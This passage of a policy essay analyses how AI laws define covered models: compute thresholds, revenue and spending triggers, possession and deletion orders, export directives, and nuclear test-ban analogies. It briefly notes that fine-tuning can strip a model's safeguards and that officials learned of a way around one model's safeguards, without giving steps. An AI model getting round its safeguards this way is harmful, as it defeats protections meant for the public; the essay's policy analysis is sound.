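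Suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The line for a modifier is

(1.2 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

A bank that fine-tunes the model for a week on sixteen H100 chips adds about 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of one percent of the original, so it has not made a new model. To reach the threshold for becoming a provider, a company would need about 1,600 H100s for four weeks. A company that added 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would become a provider, and would also have to notify the Commission because the original model had systemic risk. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only what it changed.

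A modifier often can't do this calculation because developers keep their compute figures secret. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* gives the fallback threshold as a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the main rule sets the threshold at 2 × 10^25, but a modifier who can't find out the original figure has to use about 3.3 × 10^24, a sixth of that.

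Companies can also easily stay under the rule's threshold. If one company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to the 1.2 × 10^25 model, and a second company then adds the same amount to the result, neither has used a third of the compute behind the model it started from, but the final version has been trained with 50% more compute than the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle who must ensure that these smaller modifications comply. This seems to leave the original provider responsible for changes it did not make and may not know about.

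The fraction of compute used to modify a model is a weak guide to how much the model has changed. A few days of fine-tuning can remove a published model's safeguards, which may matter more for safety than months of extra training in French. The Commission chose a high threshold to spare small businesses, a reasonable aim for documentation rules, but such a threshold would be a poor way to decide whether someone had made a banned system.

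The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. When the original provider trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, with a lifecycle that began at the main pre-training run. This prevents a company from avoiding its duties by renaming each version. The company must keep the documentation current and keep assessing the model's risks for as long as it is in use.

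SB 53 has no equivalent fraction. It counts operations from both the original run and later modifications. If a startup uses sixteen chips for a week to add 10^22 operations to a published model that already took 1.2 × 10^26, one reading is that the startup has trained a frontier model. The more natural reading is that it has modified one, but the statute could be clearer. Either way, the revenue test would exempt a small startup from most of the duties.

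### Strong models below the line, and too many above it

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which tests these definitions sooner than their drafters probably expected. Under SB 53, such a model is not a frontier model. If its developer has trained another model above that threshold, SB 53 still covers the developer but requires release reports only for its frontier models. If the developer has never trained a model above the threshold, SB 53 does not cover it, however capable its models are. New York's law uses the same threshold and has the same problem.

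According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. In the meantime, a legal term can drift away from the goal it stood for, which *Concepts in advanced AI governance* calls "governance misspecification".

The EU's compute threshold can stay useful for longer because it is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about fifteen months. The Commission would then have to designate strong models one at a time. It might not learn of them early, because the guidelines do not currently require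 companies to notify it of strong models below the compute thresholds.

Forecasters worried about the opposite problem when the thresholds were new. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that total compute devoted to AI would grow about fourfold a year, assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

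| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. That June, Epoch AI counted just over 30 above the lower threshold. Kumar and Manning tested their method by "predicting" the years 2020 to 2023, and every real figure fell within their intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the test is weaker support than it seems. Their database also omits less notable models, which makes the forecasts too low, while Kaplan's figures suggest that the forecasts for 10^26 may be too high.

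Some models in the table would not fall under the AI Act because they will never reach the European market. Even so, an office that could supervise 30 models closely may not manage 165. A legislature could instead set a threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models would come within a factor of ten of the largest run each year.

A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it stops covering dangerous models as larger ones are trained. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run. If that run is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^25. When somebody completes a run of 1.2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 1.2 × 10^26, and a newcomer can escape regulation with a run of 10^26, more than three times the old threshold. The existence of a larger model doesn't make the newcomer's any safer. Developers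 would also need to know the size of their rivals' runs to work out the threshold. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing it for three months at a time, which would give developers enough notice if the sizes of the largest runs were public.

### The case for regulating large developers

A third approach gives up on defining the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies above a certain size. (Ball also wrote the essay on GPT-4o that favored applying ordinary law to users. The later proposal concerns preventive rules for the most advanced AI, and leaves ordinary law in place.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

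1. Nobody yet knows which properties make a model dangerous, and an important purpose of regulation is to find out. The law therefore has to apply before the answer is clear.
2. Training compute is a worsening proxy. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.
3. Dangerous properties would make a worse trigger for now. Experts dispute how to measure them, they may arise in the middle of training, and a company that could avoid regulation by not finding them would have a reason not to look.
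4. Rules about use fall on people who can do little. A customer cannot detect that a model learned to deceive during training. Such rules can also spread very widely: a Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.
5. Some risks do not belong to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine dozens of small models into a dangerous system.
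6. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its methods.
7. The law should therefore apply to companies that spend heavily on developing frontier AI, and should cover their activities as a whole.

Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative trigger that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this approach with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drugmaker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

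The fifth step is the strongest. Neither a compute threshold nor a capability ban covers a stolen training method. The sixth step is weaker. Although the list of leading companies may change slowly, their budgets change quickly. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over twenty times as much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. If the rest of the industry grows at a similar rate, a threshold set at a fixed sum of money will go out of date much as one set at a fixed number of operations does.

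The draft also brings back the problem of defining AI. Spending counts only if it goes toward models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" at or above the level of typical human cognition. This definition is also a hybrid, but it names an activity and identifies it by its intended product. A company with a $1.3 billion research budget might say that it spent $400 million of that on models for driving cars, and an auditor would have to decide whether the same work also improved its chatbot. Still, a dispute over existing accounts is easier to settle than one over what a model might do.

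Small firms with strong models are a harder problem, because a startup could distill a dangerous model for a few million dollars and stay well below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be adequate once dangerous abilities spread beyond the leading companies, and say they have no very good answer for that case. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk will probably appear there first. This is a fair defense of a law that gathers information, but not of a ban, because a ban on dangerous models that exempted small firms would still let those firms build them.

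They are more confident that the law could handle corporate restructuring. A company might split a $1.2 billion research budget among three subsidiaries so that each spends $400 million. American courts already look through such arrangements. Labor law can treat connected firms as one employer, and banking law has tests for who actually controls a company. Such an evasion would also be easy to notice, because there are only five to ten firms at the American frontier. Partnerships would be less clear. A cloud company might supply an independent laboratory with chips in return for a minority stake, and the statute would have to specify whether the value of those chips counts as the laboratory's spending.

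Publishing a model's weights weakens a developer-based rule for a different reason. The rule can require a large company to assess the risks before it publishes, but it does not cover others who then obtain the weights unless they are large too. For published models, such a rule works mainly as a check before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention restrictions on use and possession as a possible response to widespread dangerous models, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

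### California's two triggers

SB 53 already combines a test of the model with a test of the developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer" with a few duties. Most duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins notes that the law counts affiliates' revenue too, so a developer can't avoid the threshold simply by moving revenue to an affiliate.

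The four companies below are invented. The last column applies Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger.

| Company | Largest run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | SB 53 | $1 billion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | $3 billion | All duties | Covered |
| New laboratory living on investors' money | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $2 billion | A few duties | Covered |
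| Established laboratory with efficient methods | 9 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $3 billion | None | Covered |
| Startup with a strong distilled model | 10^24 | $20 million | $10 million | None | Not covered |

Because a company must pass both tests, SB 53 covers fewer companies than either test would alone. Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a company that has not yet sold much may have the means to build as powerful a model as a company with high revenue. Spending is a better measure of what a company can build. Revenue is a better measure of whether it can afford to comply, and California seems to have chosen it for that reason.

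In substance, SB 53 goes some way toward what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. They see a law that uses a model to decide which companies it covers, and then regulates how those companies behave, as a sensible intermediate step. California's duty to report on internal use fits that description, because the risk of using a model internally depends partly on the company's security and staff. The EU's duties are tied more closely to products. They apply to a company that places a model on the European market, and this can include using the model internally when that use is essential to a service the company sells. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only for its own research might have a good argument that the duties did not yet apply.

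### Six criteria for a legal definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett 2019) provides criteria for comparing these definitions. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It should be precise enough to give a clear answer in each case, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it, at least in principle. It should be practicable, meaning that those applying it need little effort and only information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

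Some of these criteria have legal force. EU law must not go further than its purpose requires, which counts against over-inclusive definitions, and American courts can strike down a statute if people have to guess at its meaning. Practicability and flexibility are matters of good drafting. The table applies all six criteria to four definitions, including a ban on systems that outperform people at most tasks, as in S. 5493.

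| | EU presumption at 10^25 | SB 53's line at 10^26 | Beats people at most tasks | Spends over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out harmless cases | Mostly, through rebuttal | No, it keeps weak large models | No, it covers able but harmless systems | No, it covers careful companies |
| Includes dangerous cases | If the Commission designates them | Misses efficient models | Misses narrow, dangerous systems | Misses small firms |
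| Precise | The number is, the exceptions are not | Yes | No | Mostly, apart from which spending counts |
| Understandable | Fairly | Fairly | Yes, but people will disagree about it | Yes |
| Practicable | For developers, less so for modifiers | For developers, less so for modifiers | No, it needs extensive tests | Yes, from company accounts |
| Flexible | Yes, the Commission can amend it | Only through new legislation | Yes | Until budgets outgrow it |

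Schuett sorts definitions by how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. He finds that all three kinds can be precise and practicable. He rates capability definitions more favorably than the table does because he uses different examples. He considers abilities such as physically handling objects, which a robot plainly has or lacks, whereas skill at hacking and outperforming people at most tasks are matters of degree.

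Schuett doubts that any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would satisfy the criteria, and suggests that lawmakers instead define abilities that could lead to it, as S. 5493 does with its list of precursors. These abilities are also hard to define. Schuett's definition of recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", would cover a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

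Schuett also recommends combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that rely on a particular kind of training. SB 53 combines tests of breadth, compute and revenue. Each added element excludes some harmless cases, but it can also exclude a dangerous one. That is usually worth it when the law imposes paperwork on a whole industry. When the law exists to prevent a single catastrophe, it is safer to make any one element sufficient, provided that anyone the rule covers by mistake can get out of it, as they can in the EU.

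### What a drafter has to define

These three clauses are invented, one for each approach:

- **Conduct:** No person may carry out a training run of more than 10^25 operations without a permit.
- **Status:** No person may deploy a model that can break into a well-defended computer network.
- **Developer:** Any person who spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI must report new dangerous capabilities every three months.

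The drafter of the conduct clause has to decide which operations count. Suppose a developer plans a run of exactly 10^25 operations. The run fails at 60 percent, and the developer restarts it from a checkpoint saved at 50 percent. By the end, its chips have performed 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but only 10^25 of them contributed to the finished model. The developer needed a permit if the law counts every operation the chips performed, but not if it counts only the operations that shaped the final weights.

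Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other questions. One is whether the law counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, or to test a technique that brought no improvement. If future models go on learning while customers use them, training never finishes, and the total could pass the 10^25 threshold after release. A covered model might also generate a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. These questions can be answered, but states may answer them differently, and a developer could then need a permit in one state and not in another.

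The drafter of the status clause must choose the test, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the state of mind that makes a violation a crime. The drafter must also choose between a fixed level of ability and a moving one. The EU compares each model with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises as AI improves. This makes sense for deciding which companies need the closest supervision, but it would be absurd in a ban, because a company could make its forbidden model lawful by waiting for a rival to build a stronger one.

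The developer clause needs rules on which spending counts, over what period, and how to treat affiliates, investors and donated computing time. It also needs a rule for when a company stops being covered. If a developer spends $1.1 billion one year and $900 million the next, its reporting duty may lapse while its most dangerous model is still in use. The drafter could keep the duty in place for as long as the company operates any model it built while covered.

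The developer clause avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Under a rule about models, someone must decide whether a fine-tuned version, a merger of two old models or the same model with better tools requires a new report. A company that reports every three months on everything it trains, stores or deploys can define a new model however it likes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also require companies to report any major decision made between quarterly reports that is likely to bring a large gain in capability.

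If the developer clause replaced "must report" with "may not train", the same training run would be a crime for a large company and lawful for a small one. Developer size is a sensible basis for deciding who must file reports and admit inspectors, but a ban meant to keep a dangerous model from existing has to apply to everyone who could build it.

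## Possession and the fate of systems that already exist

A ban on training has no effect on a model whose training is already finished. A ban on a kind of system can apply to every copy, including copies made lawfully before the ban, if the law forbids possession as well as development. Suppose Developers A and B both finished their training runs a year before a new law takes effect. A used more than 10^24 FLOP, but its model scores only 45 on the invented hacking test, while B used less and its model scores 80.

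| New law | A's weak model | B's strong model |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^24 FLOP | A may keep it | B may keep it |
| No developing a model that scores above 70 | A may keep it | B may keep it |
| No possessing a model that scores above 70 | A may keep it | B must give up every copy |
| No possessing a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP | A must give up every copy | B may keep it |

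Miotti's proposed treaty takes the approach in the last row. People who download a model would find this hard to obey, because they rarely know how much compute went into it. They can at least test the model for a capability, though the test may miss it.

### Possession as an act

American law treats possession as an act, even though someone may own a banned thing for years without doing anything with it. Even in *Robinson*, the Supreme Court accepted that California could punish possession of narcotics. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have borrowed from, counts possession as an act if the person knowingly obtained or received the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have been able to end that control (section 2.01(4)).

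A person who downloads a model knowingly obtains it. A company that discovers a stranger's model on its servers did not knowingly obtain it, but commits the act of possession if it leaves the file there for long enough. The Code does not specify how long that is. Deleting one file takes seconds, but finding every backup, checkpoint and laptop copy of a model that 300 engineers have worked on could take weeks.

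A person can know they possess something without knowing what it can do. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), federal agents found a rifle that somebody had altered to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. Staples said it had never fired automatically while he owned it. The Supreme Court held that the prosecutor had to prove he knew of the features that made it a machine gun. A company whose model has an undiscovered hacking ability is in a similar position, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would protect the company less because the bill's criminal penalties also cover recklessness.

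The Constitution forbids legislatures to punish people for acts that were lawful at the time, but this gives little protection to someone who keeps a newly banned thing. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a Georgia man had lawfully bought liquor for his family and guests before the state banned possession of it. A sheriff seized the liquor, and Samuels sued to get it back. The Supreme Court ruled against him. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that Georgia was punishing him for keeping the liquor after the law changed, not for having bought it. By the same reasoning, Congress could punish B for keeping the model, but not for last year's training.

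A legislature can instead exempt whatever people already own. When Congress banned new machine guns for civilians in 1986, it let owners keep and sell the ones they had lawfully registered, so the number of those guns can only fall. A similar exemption for AI models would have to specify whether a copy made after the ban counts as an old model or a new one. If it counts as old, people could copy a single exempt model without limit. Announcing an exemption in advance would also give developers a reason to finish dangerous models before the deadline.

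### Banned goods and forfeited goods

The state can also take property that is lawful to own. In *One 1958 Plymouth Sedan v. Pennsylvania* (1965), officers searched a car without a warrant and found 31 cases of liquor without state tax seals. Pennsylvania tried to keep the car because its owner had used it to carry untaxed liquor. The Supreme Court held that the state could not use evidence from an illegal search to take the car. The Court said there is "nothing even remotely criminal in possessing an automobile". By contrast, a court would not return goods such as illegal narcotics, even after an unlawful search, because possessing them is a crime.

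Lawyers call the narcotics contraband *per se* and the Plymouth derivative contraband. Under a ban on possessing models that score above 70, B's model would be contraband *per se*. If inspectors found it in an unlawful search, the prosecution might collapse, but B would probably not get the model back. Under a cap on training, the chips that A used for an oversized run would be derivative contraband, like the Plymouth. The resulting model would be the product of the offence rather than a tool for committing it, but it too would be lawful to own unless the statute made it forfeit. A drafter who wants a training cap to remove the products of illegal runs therefore has to add a clause for that purpose.

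Forfeiture can take property from owners who did nothing wrong. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let Michigan take a car that a man had used for sex with a prostitute, without compensating his wife, who owned half of it and knew nothing about the offence. Most federal forfeiture law has protected innocent owners since 2000. An AI statute would need similar protection for cloud companies, because developers that break a training cap will often have used somebody else's chips.

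### Orders to delete models

American regulators have already made companies destroy models because of how the companies built or used them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued the first such order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2024), the order covered both the data and any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from it. Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *The Deletion Remedy* that such orders extend beyond the data because a model can remain useful after its owner has destroyed everything it was trained on.

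Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, is a clearer example. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition by default for most users and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses, all the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos. Mintz (2024), another law firm, reports that the company had ninety days to do this and confirmed in January 2022 that it had. Mintz takes the confirmation as proof that these orders lead to the destruction of algorithms. It is reasonable evidence that Everalbum complied, but the company was reporting on itself, and no inspection could rule out a surviving copy.

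Such an order is a remedy for conduct, even though it affects a system. Everalbum could have kept exactly the same weights, however well they recognised faces, if it had trained them on photos from people who had agreed.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* divides compulsory deletion orders, usually called "algorithmic disgorgement", into those based on unlawful data and those based on unlawful use. Its example of unlawful use is the FTC's 2023 settlement with the drugstore chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete its models because of how it had used them, much as a smuggler can forfeit a car used to carry contraband.

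A legislature could attach a similar remedy to a compute cap by requiring anyone who exceeds the cap to delete the resulting model. This would stop developers from profiting from illegal runs, but it would destroy A's weak model and let B keep its strong one. The words "in whole or in part" could also make the remedy too broad. If A's model had written one percent of the training text for forty other companies' models, an order covering everything derived from A's run would force all forty companies to start again.

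Deletion is harder to secure when someone other than the wrongdoer holds the model. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without telling the users. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, the FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, in March 2026 without a financial penalty, and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) describes the settlement as a permanent ban on misrepresenting how the companies collect and share data. Clarifai then told Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted the photos and every model trained on them. The models had lasted for up to twelve years after the original breach. A possession offence applies to whoever has the file, including later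 holders who are beyond the reach of a remedy that binds only the wrongdoer.

### The superintelligence bill and the MIRI treaty

Under the September summary from Sanders and Casar, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. The summary does not mention possession, but Reason reports that the bill they introduced later that month does, at least for "precursor" systems.

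Supervised destruction is hard to combine with a possession offence. A company that discovers on Monday that it holds a banned system, and waits until Friday for an official to arrive, has knowingly possessed it for four days. If the company deletes the system on Monday night instead, the agency cannot verify that it destroyed the right files or find out whether anyone had copied them. Deleting records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison. The bill would work better if it gave companies a short deadline for reporting and protected them from prosecution for possession while they waited for the official.

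Whether a banned system should be destroyed depends partly on how long the ban will last. A company has a fair case for locking away a system covered only by the bill's temporary pause, since next year's rules may permit it. Storing a permanently banned system only adds the risk that somebody will steal it.

Compensation would also be in dispute, because leading models are expensive to build. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas did not have to compensate a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned beer. The government would rely on that decision if it banned models as dangerous. MIRI's proposal would instead move lawfully owned chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could do this through its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires payment.

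MIRI's treaty has detailed rules for destroying chips but none for destroying weights. Governments would have 120 days to find all clusters larger than sixteen H100s and move them to declared sites. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Existing models, by contrast, would stay in use, subject to the cap on further training. In the published version of their paper, Scher and colleagues describe preserving access to current, safe AI as one of the agreement's purposes.

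The draft treaty does not specify what happens to a partly trained model after an illegal training run is stopped. A government that discovers such a run must report and halt it, and only the treaty's technical body can let it resume. If a laboratory secretly trained for six months and inspectors stopped the run at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit, the laboratory would have broken the treaty, but no clause would order it to delete the checkpoints. Article I would not clearly require deletion either, because it forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence but does not mention possessing it.

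The draft relies on controlling chips instead, since a model is only a file until someone runs it. This is clearest in the withdrawal rules of the version from *If Anyone Builds It*. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice. During that time, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, so that it can no longer train or deploy dangerous systems, but it can apparently keep its model weights.

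### When a lawful model fails a later test

A model can become unlawful without changing. Suppose B's model had scored only 66 when B finished training it, so B could legally keep it and sell access to it. Eighteen months later, researchers publish a better way of prompting models, and the same model scores 78 when retested with this method.

If the statute requires knowledge, B becomes liable only if it keeps the model after seeing this result. A workable statute would tell B what to do next, in roughly this order:

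1. Stop customers and staff from using the model, and stop training it further.
2. Report the result to the regulator within a few days.
3. Find and lock down every copy, including backups, compressed versions and copies at cloud companies.
4. Identify any other models that B or its customers built from this one.
5. Destroy the copies, or remove the banned ability, while an inspector watches.

An individual might be able to refuse to report by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register a sawn-off shotgun when registering it would have meant confessing that he possessed it illegally. Companies do not have this privilege, so the reporting duty could be enforced against B but perhaps not against a hobbyist with the same file. Immunity for people who report promptly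 would solve this.

Destroying the final file may achieve less than it seems to. In the original version of the example, B's model scored 68 after seven weeks of training, 74 after eight and 80 after nine. Suppose B destroys everything from week eight onwards and keeps the lawful checkpoint from week seven. At a rate of six points a week and 10^23 FLOP a week, B needs only

(70 − 68) ÷ 6 × 10^23 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

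to reach the limit again, or a little over two days on its 160 chips. An order to destroy a model therefore has to cover recent checkpoints too, or come with a ban on training them further. The words "can easily be modified" in the September summary would probably cover the week-seven checkpoint. MIRI's cap on post-training would not stop the extra training, because 3.3 × 10^22 is well below 10^23, but inspectors would have to approve it.

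Removing the dangerous ability would preserve the rest of the model, but it is hard to prove that the removal worked. Researchers have often restored supposedly removed knowledge with a little fine-tuning, so a low score after removal is weaker evidence than a low score from a model that never learned the material. A regulator might reasonably accept removal if B keeps the weights on its own servers and controls all further training, but should be much more reluctant if B plans to publish the weights.

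### Two models withdrawn in one evening

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two existing models without defining a banned kind of system. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive received on 12 June ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

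American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in applying such controls to frontier models, and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company that could already check nationality might have kept serving Americans.

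The directive named two models, but it restricted an act, giving certain people access to them. Naming the models made clear which ones it covered but gave Anthropic no chance to prepare, and the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. It replied that the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. With a published capability threshold, both sides would have had something to test that claim against. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments, provided it does so through a transparent process set out in statute.

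The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic could restore access quickly because the order had restricted access without requiring it to delete the weights. If officials had ordered the company to destroy both models and reversed the decision eighteen days later, it would have had to train them again. Suspension is the better remedy when a regulator acts quickly on uncertain evidence, though it leaves a dangerous model in storage if the evidence turns out to be right.

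China published draft export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that they list 23 AI technologies and cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The controls would therefore apply if a Chinese company installed a restricted model on servers in São Paulo, but not if it let a customer in Brazil use the same model on servers in Shanghai. The American directive, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using the models even though the weights never left Anthropic's control.

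The Chinese approach makes sense if the main worry is losing control of the technology, because a foreign customer with online access never holds the file. It also spares companies from checking their users' nationality. But the commerce ministry says it also wants to prevent misuse, and the exemption suits that aim poorly, since a criminal can plan a break-in through a website as easily as with a private copy. The company could at least monitor such a user and cut off access. The list is still a draft, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

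### Published weights

Neither government could have withdrawn a model that anyone can download. The Chinese draft reflects this limit by exempting technology already public through open-source releases or papers. MIRI also accepts the limit. Two of the models that Scher and colleagues list as exceeding their 10^24 FLOP cap, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), have published weights.

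Controlling chips would do little to stop people from running existing models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each the file takes up 671 gigabytes. Nine H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it with some room to spare, and MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. A government couldn't sensibly ban the software that runs these files either. Developers usually store weights in an interoperable format, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes, so the same programs run thousands of harmless models.

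A possession offence would at least apply to copies people have already downloaded. Companies and universities would delete the model, and the main download sites would remove it, making it harder for new users to get. But the people most likely to keep a copy are those who want it for the banned ability, and they can hide it on a pocket-sized drive. Many others would break the law without realising it. Someone who downloaded a general-purpose model two years ago to summarise documents will probably not hear that a new test has put it on a banned list. A fair statute would punish only people who knew the model was of the banned kind, and would give them time to delete it.

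The most useful measures may be ones that leave existing copies of a model alone. If a published model is good at finding flaws in software, defenders can run it on their own programs and repair what it finds before attackers exploit it. This defense is available for computer networks but much less so for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software patch. A legislature can also limit further post-training, as MIRI proposes, which at least slows attempts to make the model more dangerous.

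All of this is a poor substitute for acting before publication, when the developer holds the only copies and a regulator can order a suspension, a repair or supervised destruction if the model fails a test. A rule could require developers to keep new models on their own servers for, say, a year before publishing the weights. In the example above, B's model failed a test eighteen months after training, so a year would not have been enough.

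## What weapons treaties and crop regulation show

Governments have had to choose between conduct rules and status rules for nuclear tests, missiles, poisons, landmines and genetically altered crops. Most of the resulting laws are decades older than the AI proposals, and some of the states they bound had strong reasons to evade them. The history of these laws shows what accusers had to prove and where the definitions failed.

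### A ban on nuclear explosions that doesn't define one

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is close to a pure conduct rule. In the text printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each state promises to conduct no nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", and to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. According to *Article I*, an American commentary on the treaty, states may still design and build nuclear weapons, and the ban does not cover their use in war.

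The words "any other" make the ban apply whatever an explosion's purpose, so an accuser has to prove only that a nuclear explosion took place. The wording comes from a 1963 treaty that banned nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. Its negotiators saw that any nuclear explosion could bring military benefits, so a state might pass off a weapons test as a civilian project. In the 1990s China wanted to keep the option of peaceful underground explosions, but it eventually conceded.

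The treaty does not define "explosion". American negotiators thought a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble, but the lack of one left room for argument about very small tests. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, records that the United States and Britain favored "hydronuclear" tests, in which a chain reaction starts but releases very little energy. China feared that it lacked the technology for such tests and wanted to ban any test that released nuclear energy. Indonesia wanted to ban all testing of nuclear weapons, explosive or not.

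The American definition of a zero-yield nuclear test once allowed the release of energy equal to four pounds of TNT. China refused to accept that "zero = 4 lb", as the Acronym Institute puts it. In August 1995 France dropped its own demand for a threshold, and a day later President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

Even so, "zero" allows some release of nuclear energy. The American commentary lists several experiments that remain lawful, including subcritical ones, in which the chain reaction dies out, and ones that use lasers to fuse atoms in tiny pellets. In April 2025 a laser shot at the National Ignition Facility in California released 8.6 megajoules, more than the energy in four pounds of TNT, which is about 7.6 megajoules. A four-pound limit would therefore have permitted hydronuclear tests and prohibited the laser shot, the reverse of how the United States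 reads the treaty.

Seismometers can detect most underground nuclear explosions, but a test with a yield of a few pounds inside a steel vessel may leave nothing to detect from abroad. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to zero yield. The Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty, replied that the government had presented no credible evidence and that the agency had falsely suggested that states interpret the ban differently. On-site inspections might have settled the matter, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force. To enter into force, it must be ratified by 44 named states (Arms Control Association, 2025), and the United States, Russia and China are among those whose ratification is missing.

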